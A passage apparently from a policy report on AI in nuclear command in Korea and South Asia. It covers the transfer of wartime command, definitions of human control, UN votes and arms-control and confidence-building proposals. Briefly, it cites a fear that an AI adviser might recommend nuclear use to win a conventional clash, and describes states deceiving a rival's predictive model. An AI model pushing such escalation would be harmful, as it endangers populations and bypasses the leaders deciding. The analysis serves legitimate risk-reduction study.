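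Arie does not explain exactly how. One likely reason is that an American president would be less willing to risk war for an ally if the war were more likely to become nuclear and reach American cities. Su's scenario, in which North Korean hackers compromise the American command system, is another, and it would damage the guarantee even if the president intended to honour it.

AI could also make the US promise to defend South Korea more believable. Arie expected it to make intercepting North Korean missiles more efficient, and a president confident of stopping a small attack might be more willing to defend Seoul. But Arie warned that the same defences would alarm China and Russia, which might expand or change their forces in response.

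Arie thought it essential to consult Japan and South Korea about these risks, and wanted their experts to help develop scenarios of how AI might lead to nuclear use. South Korea has since gained a suitable forum in the Nuclear Consultative Group, which it and the United States created under the Washington Declaration of April 2023. The group first met in Seoul that July. Almost three years later, Choi advised the two allies to discuss AI safeguards, which suggests that she did not think the existing consultation was enough.

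Consultation has not restored South Korean confidence either. In *Growing Divergence* (2025), Do Young Lee finds that public trust in the American guarantee has fallen despite the declaration, the new group and more visible American deployments. Lee attributes the decline to a growing difference in how Americans and South Koreans interpret North Korea's nuclear strategy and want to respond to it.

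Sharing an AI system would not remove that difference. If both allies received the same alert about a North Korean launcher leaving its base, Americans might see a signal meant for Washington while South Koreans saw preparation for an attack on Seoul. The software could deliver information faster but leave the allies less time to settle their disagreement.

Cho wants South Korea to take part in every stage of extended deterrence, from sharing information to joint planning and execution, because any American nuclear strike would probably hit North Korea and the South would feel the consequences directly. Cho also recommends that South Korea acquire the potential to build its own nuclear weapons in case the American guarantee fails. If AI did weaken trust in the United States, it could strengthen the case for a South Korean bomb and so remove the nuclear asymmetry that now sets the peninsula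 apart from South Asia.

### Wartime command and combined planning

An American general would command the combined US and South Korean forces in a war. South Korea aims to take over this command, known as wartime operational control, by 2028. Choi reports that the allies' combined command system, in use since 2015, will gain AI that analyses the battlefield and supports decisions. The South Korean firm Hanwha Systems has a 93.7 billion won contract to improve the system. South Korea expects the new version to be operational in 2029, so a South Korean general could take command a year before it is ready.

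In *전작권 전환, 그 이후는 준비돼 있는가* ("Are We Ready for What Follows the Transfer of Wartime Command?"), Yang (2026) doubts that equipment is the main problem. Yang argues that a wartime commander must be able to gather intelligence, select targets, manage a crisis and control escalation. Acquiring a particular system or passing a particular exercise does not prove that the armed forces can do this. AI may help most with intelligence and targeting. Controlling escalation is harder to automate because it requires judging what North Korea will think.

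Cha Du-hyeogn, Asan's vice president, argues that the planned transfer of wartime command relies on an outdated picture of war. In *10여년만 전작권 논의, 핵 현실에서 시작해야* ("The First Wartime Command Debate in a Decade Must Start from Nuclear Reality"), Cha (2025) says the allies set three conditions for it in 2014. South Korea must be able to lead the combined defence, the alliance must be able to respond to the North's nuclear weapons and missiles, and the region must be stable enough. Cha argues that North Korea's short-range nuclear weapons and its 2022 nuclear law have changed what each condition means.

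Cha adds in *전작권 전환, 무리한 추진의 위험성* ("The Dangers of Forcing the Transfer of Wartime Command") that any major war in Korea would now involve nuclear weapons, and that South Korea would struggle to replace American nuclear submarines, bombers and missile-warning satellites. The satellites matter especially for AI because South Korea's software, however good, would still need some warning data from the United States.

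Yang (2025), in *K 방산에 사이버공격 급증…한국군은 안녕한가* ("Cyberattacks on Korea's Defence Industry Are Surging: Are the Armed Forces All Right?"), quotes Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, as saying in November 2025 that South Korea would lead the conventional defence against the North. The Kill Chain, South Korea's plan for pre-emptive strikes, is part of that defence, so Seoul could gain more control over the strike most likely to provoke North Korean nuclear use while Washington kept control of the nuclear response. Each government would then have reason to worry that the other might draw it into a nuclear war.

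Cha and Yang proposed in 2023 that South Korea develop the three-axis system as part of the alliance instead of treating it as an independent force. This would give South Korean planners better access to American intelligence and give the United States more influence over a decision to pre-empt. Seoul would lose some of the independence that made the system attractive when South Koreans doubted the American guarantee.

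In February 2025 the South Korean defence ministry announced that it would test a new generative AI system the following month in Freedom Shield, an exercise with the United States. It would be the first such test in a joint drill, according to a Korea Herald report reproduced in Salisbury CND's *Testing out generative AI in South Korea-US military drill* (2025). The Korea Economic Institute, a think tank in Washington, recommends going further. In *The Future of U.S.-South Korea Defense Industry Cooperation on AI and Cybersecurity*, it proposes an industrial and technological partnership to replace South Korea's traditional dependence on the United States.

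Choi wants shared protocols before AI spreads through the combined command, so that software does not determine how fast a conflict moves. She does not specify what the protocols should contain. The allies would at least have to decide whether an AI system may recommend a strike on nuclear missiles, how officers should check the recommendation, and whether both presidents must approve the strike. Requiring both approvals would make a mistaken strike less likely, but it would take up some of the minutes South Korea hopes to save with AI.

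## Human control over nuclear decisions

India warned about automated nuclear command a decade before its 1998 nuclear tests. K. N. Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, raised the subject in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, which the Indian government printed in January 1988. According to Topychkanov, who quotes the speech, Singh said that militaries were redesigning surveillance, target identification and strike assessment around satellites and "fifth generation computers", a 1980s term for machines intended to run AI. He thought this put command systems in danger of becoming "increasingly automated".

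All the functions on Singh's list can influence a leader before any launch order, while officers are working out what is happening and choosing targets. Most later statements about human control, including India's, concern the order itself.

### Why a human should decide

Regional experts agree that a person must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but they give different reasons. Roy's reason, in Topychkanov's collection, was partly that machine learning enabled weapons to perform tasks unaided but not yet to make complex decisions with human flexibility, intuition and ethical judgement. She accepted more autonomy in missile defence, where the response has to be immediate, than in weapons used against populated areas, where a small fault could kill many people.

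Sial pointed to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union both hoped that AI would give leaders more time but saw the danger of letting it make launch decisions. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, an automated command system, but meant to activate it only if an attack destroyed the country's leadership. Sial expected Pakistan, like other nuclear-armed states, to avoid giving its nuclear weapons complete autonomy.

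Sethi calls deterrence a "mind game". She argues that no two crises are alike, and that ending one takes intuition and creativity that AI lacks.

Roy's technical argument is now the most dated, because AI has improved greatly since 2020. A government that kept humans in charge only because the software was immature would have no reason to continue once it matured. In December 2024, the commander of Russia's nuclear missile forces called replacing a human in the decision "currently impractical", which similarly leaves open the possibility of doing so later. Sethi's argument would still hold if software became faster and more accurate, but not necessarily if it became good at understanding people.

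Roy's other argument, about predictability, would apply even if AI were capable. She asks readers to imagine autonomous weapons reacting to one another on a battlefield as unpredictably as trading programs did in the "flash crash" of May 2010. The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because a nuclear strike is irreversible, while share prices recovered most of their losses the same day.

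Requiring human approval on each side might not prevent two AI systems from escalating in response to each other. Suppose Indian software recommended dispersing missile launchers whenever Pakistan dispersed its own, and Pakistani software did the same. A routine exercise could then put both forces on alert within hours, even if an officer approved every step. Each officer might see the other side's actions as a threat without realising that they were a response to their own side's.

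### Pakistan's warheads and the always–never dilemma

In 2020, Sial described Pakistan's command system as "assertive", meaning that the leadership keeps control at the centre instead of delegating it to field commanders. The prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, and the Strategic Plans Division serves as its secretariat. The commanders of the strategic forces hold the missiles but the division holds the warheads, so an officer acting without permission would have no warhead to launch. Sial added that foreign scrutiny of Pakistan's political stability after the 11 September 2001 attacks encouraged the country to take nuclear control more seriously.

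Any such system involves what specialists call the *always–never dilemma*. Leaders want weapons that always work when they order a launch and never work for anyone else, but a safeguard against misuse can also block a legitimate order. For example, if each officer had a 5% chance of being out of contact during a war, requiring two officers to approve a launch instead of one would raise the chance that a legitimate order failed from 5% to almost 10%. Sial says Pakistan handles the dilemma by keeping tight control in peacetime and preparing for prompt use in a crisis.

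Storing warheads separately from missiles also helps if everyone believes a faulty warning, because someone might discover the mistake while crews are fetching and fitting the warheads. Once the warheads are fitted, much more depends on whether the leader can judge the warning correctly.

Sial expects sea-based weapons to remove this protection. Pakistan has tested a submarine-launched version of its Babur cruise missile, with a range of 450 kilometres. A submarine on patrol cannot leave its warheads in storage on land. Sial concludes that Pakistan's force would become a "ready arsenal" with shorter launch times.

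Keeping codes on shore could preserve some central control, but a submarine hiding from the Indian navy might be out of contact when the order came, leaving its crew unable to fire. Pakistan would have to accept that risk or give the crew the ability to fire without an order. India may already face this choice if, as SIPRI estimates suggest, one of its submarines now goes on patrol with nuclear weapons.

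### What the leader sees, believes and has time to check

Software with no formal authority to launch nuclear weapons can still influence the leader who has that authority. It can determine which reports the leader sees, make one explanation look more convincing than another, or speed up events until there is no time to ask questions.

Sethi argues that AI is increasingly part of nuclear architectures even though human control is widely accepted. Much of it is in supporting systems that gather intelligence, process data and identify targets. A human still makes the final decision, but the way these systems collect and interpret information affects that decision. Sethi does not name a system in India or Pakistan that does this, so her case is stronger for nuclear-armed states in general than for South Asia.

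An adversary could also exploit a leader's trust in software. A paper from the USI of India, a military institute in New Delhi, suggests that a state expecting its rival's AI to predict its moves might behave aggressively or deceptively to manipulate the model. The rival's leader would then receive a confident forecast distorted by that behavior. The paper still treats AI as central to protecting nuclear networks from cyberattack, which helps explain why experts who worry about AI rarely want to exclude it altogether.

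An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the fighting of May 2025 the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming Indian BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, see this as a significant incentive for Pakistan to add AI to its response systems. But faster software would not have determined whether the warhead was nuclear, because a radar track shows a missile's path and not its payload. Pakistan could gain more time by deciding in advance to wait for the missile to land.

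### One order and six definitions

Su and colleagues found in October 2025 that states broadly agree on human control over nuclear decisions but have not defined which actions must remain under human control. France, Britain and the United States endorsed the principle in a joint paper in 2022, and Presidents Xi and Biden did so in November 2024. Pakistan endorsed it at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, but India did not. Some governments may mean that a person must approve each action, while others may mean that a person must be able to intervene.

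Officials from some countries without nuclear weapons fear that insisting on human control of these weapons makes their use by humans seem legitimate. The United States left the principle of human control out of a 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other governments' support.

A 2024 UN report, summarised by Su and colleagues, describes a more demanding standard for autonomous weapons. Operators need enough information about the weapon and the situation to comply with international law, and they must be able to exercise judgement, change the mission and switch the system off. The standard for nuclear command, set out in a General Assembly resolution of December 2025, is broader but vaguer. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the resolution demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear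 command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.

A hypothetical case shows how much these definitions differ. India and Pakistan are fighting a conventional war, and Pakistan has fitted some of its nuclear warheads to missiles. In one hour, 400 reports reach Pakistan's command centre. Software discards 380 as duplicates or noise and ranks the remaining 20. The top-ranked report describes a group of Indian missiles, which the software classifies with 90% confidence as the start of an attack on Pakistan's nuclear forces. One of the discarded reports is an intercepted Indian order to hit a single airfield and then stop.

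The prime minister has four minutes. The military advisers, who have seen only the 20 reports, recommend launching before the Indian missiles land. The prime minister asks whether the warning is reliable, hears that the software did well in tests, and approves the launch.

| Definition of human control | Does the case meet it? |
|---|---|
| A human decides to use nuclear weapons (India's stated position) | Yes |
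| A human is in the loop, so no launch can happen without approval | Yes |
| A human is on the loop, watching the system and able to stop it | For the launch, yes; for the filter, only if an officer was checking what it discarded |
| A human is in the loop for every action critical to informing the decision (US policy, 2022) | Probably not, because nobody approved the choice of reports |
| Humans control and oversee the command systems (UN resolution, 2025) | Unclear, because earlier testing might count as oversight |
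| Humans have enough information to exercise judgement (UN report on autonomous weapons, 2024) | No |

The case fully meets the simplest definitions of human control but still ends in a nuclear launch that the discarded report might have prevented. No public evidence suggests that Pakistan's command network, the SCCSS, filters warnings this way, but a promise that humans will decide would not rule it out.

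One objection is that leaders have always relied on other people to filter information. Staff officers also discard reports, and a tired officer might have overlooked the same intercepted order. Software might even have caught it. A ban on using machines to sort warnings would be unworkable, since ordinary radar already removes signals that its designers consider irrelevant.

A prime minister can ask an officer which reports they left out and why, but software that filters reports may not be able to explain its choices. Advisers who all look at the same filtered list also lose the chance to correct one another. Human control in the stronger sense would therefore require a second source of warning that does not pass through the same software, and someone to examine the reports the software discards.

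Some of Sethi's safeguards would help more than others in this case. She recommends an air gap, meaning no electronic connection, between the launch command and the systems for warning and decision support. This would stop software from launching a missile, but advisers would still pass the mistaken warning to the prime minister. She also suggests that states might stop AI from generating policy options, but this would not help here because humans proposed the launch. Her call for more opportunities to slow the process down is more useful, since another ten minutes might have given someone enough time to find the intercepted order. Sethi acknowledges that nobody could verify such commitments.

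### How the four states voted at the United Nations

Mexico introduced the resolution on AI in nuclear command, together with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved it on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. It also voted separately on some paragraphs, including one in the preamble that appears to concern the technical limits of AI. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives each country's vote.

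| State | Preamble paragraph | Resolution as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| India | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained |
| South Korea | Against | Abstained |
| North Korea | Abstained | Against |

The full General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. North Korea again voted against it, and India again abstained.

In *India's Explanation of Vote (Post-Voting)* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025), India's diplomats explained their committee vote by accepting that AI in nuclear command "raises questions" and saying that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. But they thought the subject needed more discussion because states lacked a shared understanding of some of the concepts. They also said that AI might improve nuclear command and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. In 1988, before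 India had a nuclear arsenal, Singh treated the automation of command systems only as a danger.

India's promise covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but, unlike the resolution, not the systems that inform that decision and carry it out. In the hypothetical case above, India could keep its promise and still be accused of violating the resolution. Its complaint about unclear concepts therefore has some merit, although India could have reduced the confusion by offering its own definition of human control.

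India was more supportive of a broader resolution on military AI. *India's Explanations of Vote (Post Voting)* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025) records that India voted in favour but abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict. North Korea voted against the broader resolution too, so its opposition extended beyond nuclear command.

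The roll call does not show why the other three governments voted as they did. Pakistan endorsed the Seoul principle and voted for the preamble paragraph, so it probably does not object to human control itself. It may have disliked the resolution's call for states to publish policies on the subject, because it deliberately keeps the workings of its command system vague. Requiring human oversight could conflict with the "automatic" retaliation in North Korea's 2022 nuclear law, depending on whether officers or machines would carry out the strike.

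South Korea hosted the Seoul summit, so its abstention is also unlikely to mean that it rejects the principle. Japan and every NATO member without nuclear weapons abstained as well, which suggests that reliance on American nuclear protection influenced the vote. That reliance did not determine every ally's vote, because Australia, another US ally, voted in favour. Of the US-protected countries without nuclear weapons, only South Korea opposed the preamble paragraph. It may have thought the wording was too negative about a technology central to its defence plans.

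### Indian responses to the resolution

In ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat call the resolution constructive but limited. They argue that the major nuclear-armed states opposed it to avoid commitments that might constrain them later, and they see a division between states with and without nuclear weapons. The committee vote partly supports this. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution, and the other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. But most of the abstentions came from states without nuclear weapons, many of them US allies, so dependence on another state's nuclear weapons also seems to have mattered.

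In *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, Ballawar (2026), who formerly worked with India's foreign ministry, defends the abstention. Ballawar says India supports the resolution's aim but wants rules that all states help to write, including nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This position fits India's broader disarmament policy, but India did not mention the treaty or complain of exclusion when it explained its vote. Ballawar also argues that too much automation would undermine India's no-first-use policy, which depends on political leaders making a deliberate decision.

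Ballawar's best evidence that India accepts the principle is a statement by Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri on 24 February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, where Singh had warned about automation. Misri repeated that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the passage Ballawar quotes, Misri did not extend that promise to warning or intelligence systems.

Patil and Rawat see little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because its political leaders insist on controlling nuclear weapons. They still want India to upgrade its command network to survive an attack and support retaliation, and they warn against "doctrinal rigidity" as other countries adopt AI. Stronger communications would only help a prime minister's order reach the forces, but software that sorts warnings could change what the prime minister believes before giving it.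 India could install such software without breaking its promise that a human will decide.

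## Proposals for bans, confidence-building measures and dialogue

Regional experts have proposed treaties, smaller practical agreements and regular talks, in addition to promises of human control. Governments have taken up few of these ideas, mostly as voluntary measures.

### Banning autonomous weapons

Yanitra Kumaraguru of Sri Lanka's Campaign to Stop Killer Robots makes the most ambitious proposal in Topychkanov's South Asian collection, a treaty against developing, producing or using lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). These are weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control.

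The case for the ban is mainly moral and legal. A soldier who sees a child pick up a gun from the roadside has to judge whether the child is now a fighter, and Kumaraguru thinks no algorithm should make that judgement. If a machine killed the child unlawfully, a court could not punish the machine, and the manufacturer, the programmer and the commander could each blame the others. The ban would also cover weapons whose operators only approve a machine's suggestions. An operator would need enough information and time to understand the situation, and the ability to intervene immediately before the weapon used force.

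Kumaraguru models the proposed ban on the 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before they came into general use. But the protocol prohibits only the use and transfer of these lasers, not their development or production, so the proposed ban would go considerably further. Autonomy also differs from a blinding laser, which is a separate device that an army can do without, because it is software that engineers can add to a drone, missile or air defence battery the army already needs.

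Topychkanov objects that nuclear arms control has never banned a technology during research and development, because governments usually wait until they have tested a weapon and can see how to limit it. He also objects that Kumaraguru says little about verification, and suggests that states could announce deployments in advance and confine the weapons to agreed places. He adds that a ban might not need verification at first, since the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons began without it. However, that treaty has no nuclear-armed members, and a Pakistani planner would be unlikely to rely on an unverified Indian promise.

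Topychkanov also thought that a ban on research and production would not attract India or Pakistan. He was right about India, which resists categorical bans and prefers flexible, non-binding norms under existing humanitarian law, according to Sahar Khan in APLN's commentary on South Asia. Pakistan, by contrast, is one of the more vocal supporters of legally binding limits. It would have good reason to want a treaty that restrained a richer rival, and it gives up little by supporting one while India refuses. Its diplomacy is therefore weak evidence that it would stop its own research.

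Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a few states can block agreement because decisions require consensus. Kumaraguru suggested negotiating outside the convention if necessary. The talks were still going on in February 2026, according to the closing document of that month's REAIM summit on responsible military AI.

Even a successful ban would leave out much of the software that worries nuclear analysts. It would cover an uncrewed submarine that chooses its own targets, but not a program that finds missile launchers in satellite images or ranks warnings for a prime minister.

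### Nuclear-powered weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Hwang Il-Soon and Kim Ji-Sun, the two South Korean nuclear engineers in SIPRI's East Asian volume, focus on a much smaller group of weapons. Russia's underwater drone Poseidon and its planned cruise missile Burevestnik each carry a nuclear warhead and a nuclear reactor that powers the weapon. Poseidon has no known way to drop its reactor before the attack, so the explosion would scatter the reactor's contents too.

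Hwang and Kim calculate that a small reactor producing 10 megawatts of electricity releases about as much energy in a year as a 300-kiloton warhead. For the same energy, the two produce comparable amounts of fission products, but the reactor also builds up heavy elements that decay very slowly. They estimate that the reactor's radioactivity would last more than 100,000 years, about 1,000 times longer than the warhead's. They therefore regard these weapons as huge "dirty bombs" and warn that other countries might respond by diverting spent reactor fuel into dirty bombs of their own.

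The comparison probably exaggerates the difference for a direct attack. At its reported speed of 185 kilometres an hour, Poseidon would cover its full 10,000-kilometre range in about 54 hours, less than 1% of a year. A drone that waited at sea for months would build up much more waste. Duration is also a poor measure of harm, because material that decays slowly gives off less radiation at any one time.

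Hwang and Kim base their legal argument on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. They say the new weapons directly violate it. They want disarmament meetings to discuss the subject, treaty members to pass a resolution, and governments to agree on a ban on any autonomy that takes humans out of the loop. Until then, they think states should avoid putting AI into nuclear weapons.

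Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not name any weapon, so Russia could deny that Poseidon violates it. Russia could also block a resolution, because the treaty's review conferences work by consensus. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is therefore a poor place to negotiate with the region's own nuclear-armed states, although Poseidon raises issues for all three.

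Hwang and Kim's other, more practical suggestion is that governments apply a 1986 convention to these weapons, since an uncrewed vehicle has nobody aboard to notice corrosion or a leak. The convention requires states to report a reactor accident that could spread radiation across borders, wherever the reactor is. But it deals with the reactor and not the AI, so it would not apply to a nuclear-armed drone that runs on batteries, as North Korea's Haeil probably does.

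### Nishida's conditions and spectrum

Nishida Michiru, the Japanese disarmament official who wrote for the same volume, worked out more systematically what an agreement could control. He gives four conditions that successful arms control generally has to meet:

1. The agreement brings a significant gain in strategic stability.
2. Its members can define what they are controlling and distinguish it from everything else.
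3. They can verify compliance.
4. The controlled object has few other uses, whether civilian or non-nuclear.

Cold War negotiators began with missiles and launchers because these were easier to inspect than warheads. Machine learning does badly on the last three conditions. Software that recognises a missile truck is hard to distinguish from software that recognises a delivery lorry, and the same company might sell both. Nishida adds that machine learning spreads quickly, so far more countries are likely to have autonomous weapons than the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

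He arranges the uses of AI that affect nuclear forces on a six-step spectrum, from most offensive to most defensive. Agreements should discourage uses at the offensive end and encourage those at the defensive end.

| Use of AI | Nishida's assessment | What he suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In nuclear forces | Higher risk of accidental or unauthorised use | A ban, or at least a principle of meaningful human control |
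| 2. In conventional weapons that attack nuclear forces or their command | Fear of a decapitating strike | Keep such weapons a set distance from mobile launchers |
| 3. In surveillance of nuclear forces | Helps transparency, but dangerous when combined with precise missiles | Limit the number of missiles |
| 4. In missile defence | Defensive, but weakens the other side's second strike | Visits to build confidence |
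| 5. In early warning | May prevent a mistaken launch | Encourage it, and share the algorithm with adversaries |
| 6. As a trusted adviser | May prevent a mistaken launch, but hackers could interfere | Allow moderate use, and agree not to attack or hack it |

The last step is the most questionable, given Arie Koichi's fear that an AI adviser might recommend using nuclear weapons to win a conventional confrontation. An adviser is defensive in that it does not itself attack anyone, but it may still recommend an attack.

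Sharing a warning algorithm also carries a risk. If Pakistan gave India its software, Indian engineers could check that a routine missile test would not set off an alarm, but they could also search for a way to make a real attack look harmless.

India already has precise conventional missiles, so Pakistan would see Indian surveillance as the dangerous version of step 3. Limiting the missiles would address Pakistan's fear, but India would have fewer to use against China.

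### Why replaceable software defeats inspection

If India and Pakistan banned drones that attack without a person's approval, the ban would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because a country could break it by changing software. Pakistani inspectors might examine 200 drones at an Indian base and find that every one waits for an operator to approve its target. After they left, technicians could install software that lets the drones attack without approval, then restore the approved version before the next visit. The drones would look exactly the same. To cheat on a missile limit, a country would have to build, move and hide large objects.

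Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and check it against the software on the drones during a surprise visit. But a match would prove only what was on the drones at the time. To rule out a change between visits, India would need to allow continuous monitoring of its weapons, which could reveal how to jam or deceive them.

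Nishida therefore puts more hope in limits on behaviour than in limits on weapons. Other countries can often observe behaviour from outside. For example, radar can show whether a government tested a missile on the day it had announced. The earliest US–Soviet measures mostly concerned behaviour, including the 1963 hotline and a 1971 agreement to give notice of some missile launches.

His distance rule would need changes to work in South Asia. India cannot keep drones away from Pakistani mobile launchers without knowing where the launchers are, and Pakistan hides them. A strip along the border with no armed drones would avoid this problem. If both countries kept their armed drones 100 kilometres back, a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour would take 40 minutes to reach the border. The rule would not need to distinguish autonomous drones from remotely piloted ones, and radar could detect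 many violations. The armies would object, because they bought short-range drones to attack tanks near the border.

Nishida admits that behavioural rules have weaknesses too. Nobody knows how an adversary's autonomous system would respond to advance notice of an exercise, and leaders might have no time to use a hotline. Technicians could also change the software before a friendly visit. He thinks this matters less for visits than for formal verification, because repeated visits can build confidence gradually without proving compliance. His argument is reasonable for countries that are already improving their relations, but building confidence gradually is much less useful to a government that suspects an attack is coming.

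Some engineers at SIPRI's Beijing workshop suggested designing weapons so that no component could exceed its own level of authority. A surveillance module, for instance, could report a launcher but not order an attack. This could prevent accidents, but other countries would still have to trust that the weapons were designed this way.

### Risk-reduction centres, rules at sea and talks on doctrine

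In the South Asian volume, Malinda Meegoda wants China, India and Pakistan to set up nuclear risk-reduction centres, permanent offices that exchange notifications and urgent messages, like those of the United States and Russia. The American centre took on cybersecurity in 2013, which suggests that a South Asian one could also handle AI incidents. If an Indian autonomous drone crossed the border by mistake, for example, an official could tell Pakistan within minutes through an established channel.

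Meegoda's other main proposal is an incidents-at-sea agreement, based on a 1972 US–Soviet accord that helped prevent collisions between warships. He thinks the region needs one because its navies are practising with underwater swarms. Topychkanov thinks it should cover autonomous weapons explicitly. The 1972 rules relied on captains signalling to each other and explaining dangerous manoeuvres, so a modern version would also have to specify how an uncrewed submarine identifies itself. Navies would resist any rule that made their submarines easier to find.

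Meegoda wants confidence-building measures to be legally binding, because India and Pakistan could avoid carrying out political promises. He prioritizes restraint in cyber operations that could cause physical damage. The main obstacles he identifies are that governments have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is and that, without progress on the border disputes, even good measures could collapse "at a moment's notice".

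Topychkanov, Saima Aman Sial and Dmitry Stefanovich would start with a regional dialogue on nuclear doctrine and modernisation that included AI. Each country could explain what its systems are for and learn which of them frighten the others. Topychkanov hopes this would lead to risk-reduction centres and, eventually, limits on autonomous weapons. He also suggests each government could start by publishing more about its military AI research on its own.

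Talks are easier to arrange than a ban because they need no inspectors or agreed definitions. But if India told Pakistan that its satellite software was aimed at China, Pakistan could not confirm this. China has also shown little interest in nuclear talks with India. The volume's executive summary calls a dialogue "relatively realistic", but Topychkanov writes in the conclusion that nobody expects the three countries to use AI for joint transparency or verification soon.

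Experts at the SIPRI workshops could not agree on a forum either. Suggestions included the UN Disarmament Commission, the BRICS group and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, to which China, India and Pakistan all belong. But American participants doubted that such bodies could overcome political agendas and blocs.

### The recommendations of 2026

The most recent proposals are more specific. Sethi lists seven steps, including the "air gap" between launch controls and warning systems. She would also ban the use of autonomous weapons to deliver nuclear warheads, AI that can maliciously manipulate data in nuclear command systems, and cyberattacks on those systems and on crisis communications. She thinks these steps would reduce risk even if only one country took them, provided it was fairly open about them.

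Steps that protect a country from its own mistakes help it even if its rival does not take them. If India installed an air gap, for example, its forces would be safer whatever Pakistan did. A promise not to hack, however, mainly benefits the other side.

In APLN's commentary, Sahar Khan argues that India and Pakistan can reduce the danger without "sweeping arms control agreements". She recommends that both countries publicly reaffirm human control over nuclear launches and informally agree not to hack infrastructure close to nuclear command. She also wants a special hotline for drone incidents, with procedures to establish who launched a drone and whether someone faked a radar track.

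Her most original suggestion is a "pause-and-verify" rule for automated air defences. After an ambiguous alert, a battery would need a second confirmation before it added targets. It could still shoot down an approaching drone, but could not automatically attack ten more aircraft. Each army could adopt the rule internally. The objection is that an attacker who knew about the pause could exploit it by sending a small decoy ahead of a large raid.

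In South Korea, Choi recommends crisis communication between Seoul, Washington and Pyongyang as far as possible, and AI systems designed to calm a confrontation instead of speeding it up. She thinks AI monitoring of the demilitarised zone could show, without intrusive human inspections, whether both Koreas were keeping their agreements. But North Korea would have to trust the data. Sharing the images would help, but would also show each side what the other could see.

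Choi also wants South Korea to put AI on the agenda of future inter-Korean talks and to promote international standards that put indirect pressure on the North. In *Nuclear faultlines and South Korea's choices*, the Pakistani scholar Malik (2026) calls on Seoul to lead a regional dialogue on military AI and nuclear risk, and considers the existing forums inadequate. The Conference on Interaction and Confidence Building Measures in Asia has no mandate to govern AI in a crisis. It includes China, India, Pakistan and South Korea, but not North Korea, and the United States is only an observer. Southeast Asian forums avoid confrontation by design, and US–Chinese talks exclude South Korea.

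The 2026 proposals rely less on treaties than those of 2019 and 2020. Kumaraguru wanted a worldwide ban and Meegoda wanted binding rules, whereas Sethi accepts unilateral steps and Khan accepts informal understandings. Some ideas have lasted, including Meegoda's concern about cyber operations, which reappears in both Sethi's and Khan's lists, and better crisis communication, which almost everyone wants. The newer authors also focus more on how a particular incident might unfold, such as a false radar track during a drone raid.

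They offer much less against the danger that AI surveillance will expose hidden launchers, even though Sethi and Khan both describe it. None of their recommendations limits the satellites, drones or precise missiles that India might use to find and destroy Pakistani nuclear weapons. Nishida's proposed limits on missile numbers and deployment distances addressed that danger more directly. But India would have to give up useful conventional weapons to accept them, which may explain why later authors chose easier measures.

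### What India and Pakistan have already signed

India and Pakistan have four nuclear confidence-building measures. Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) examines how well each works.

| Measure | Main obligation | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attack agreement, 1988 | Exchange the locations of nuclear facilities every 1 January and do not attack them | Lists exchanged in January 2026 |
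| Foreign secretaries' hotline, 2004 | Keep a direct line for urgent contact | Never used in a crisis, as of 2024 |
| Missile test agreement, 2005 | Give at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests | Pakistan issued an aviation notice in April 2025 |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 2007 | Report a nuclear weapon accident immediately if it could cause fallout or a risk of war | Last announced extension ended in 2022 |

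The non-attack agreement has lasted best. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reports that the latest exchange of lists was the 35th in a row, and Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) confirms that it took place in both capitals. The two countries kept up the exchange less than eight months after the fighting of May 2025.

According to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, India and Pakistan have each questioned whether the other's list of nuclear facilities is complete. The agreement does not provide for inspections, and analysts assume that the lists leave out important nuclear weapon sites. The agreement also does not clearly define "attack". It prohibits "any action" aimed at damaging a nuclear facility, which might include a cyberattack, although the two countries did not have one in mind in 1988.

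Each army could still apply the agreement to AI by programming the listed coordinates into its targeting software as places it must not strike. This would need no new treaty, but it would not protect mobile launchers or air bases missing from the lists.

The 2005 agreement is easier to check because radar can detect a ballistic missile launch. It also requires test launch sites to be at least 40 kilometres from the border. Pakistan gave notice of a possible test on 24 and 25 April 2025, just after the Pahalgam attack. South Asian Voices (2025) took this as a sign that Pakistan was still following the procedure. But the agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and the Stimson Center says India did not give notice of a submarine-launched missile test.

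On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, and India's foreign secretary did not use the hotline to explain. The Stimson Center argues that Pakistan would have been better prepared if the 2005 agreement, which requires three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, had also covered cruise missiles. This is doubtful, because India could not have given notice of an accidental launch. A prompt call on the hotline would have been more useful.

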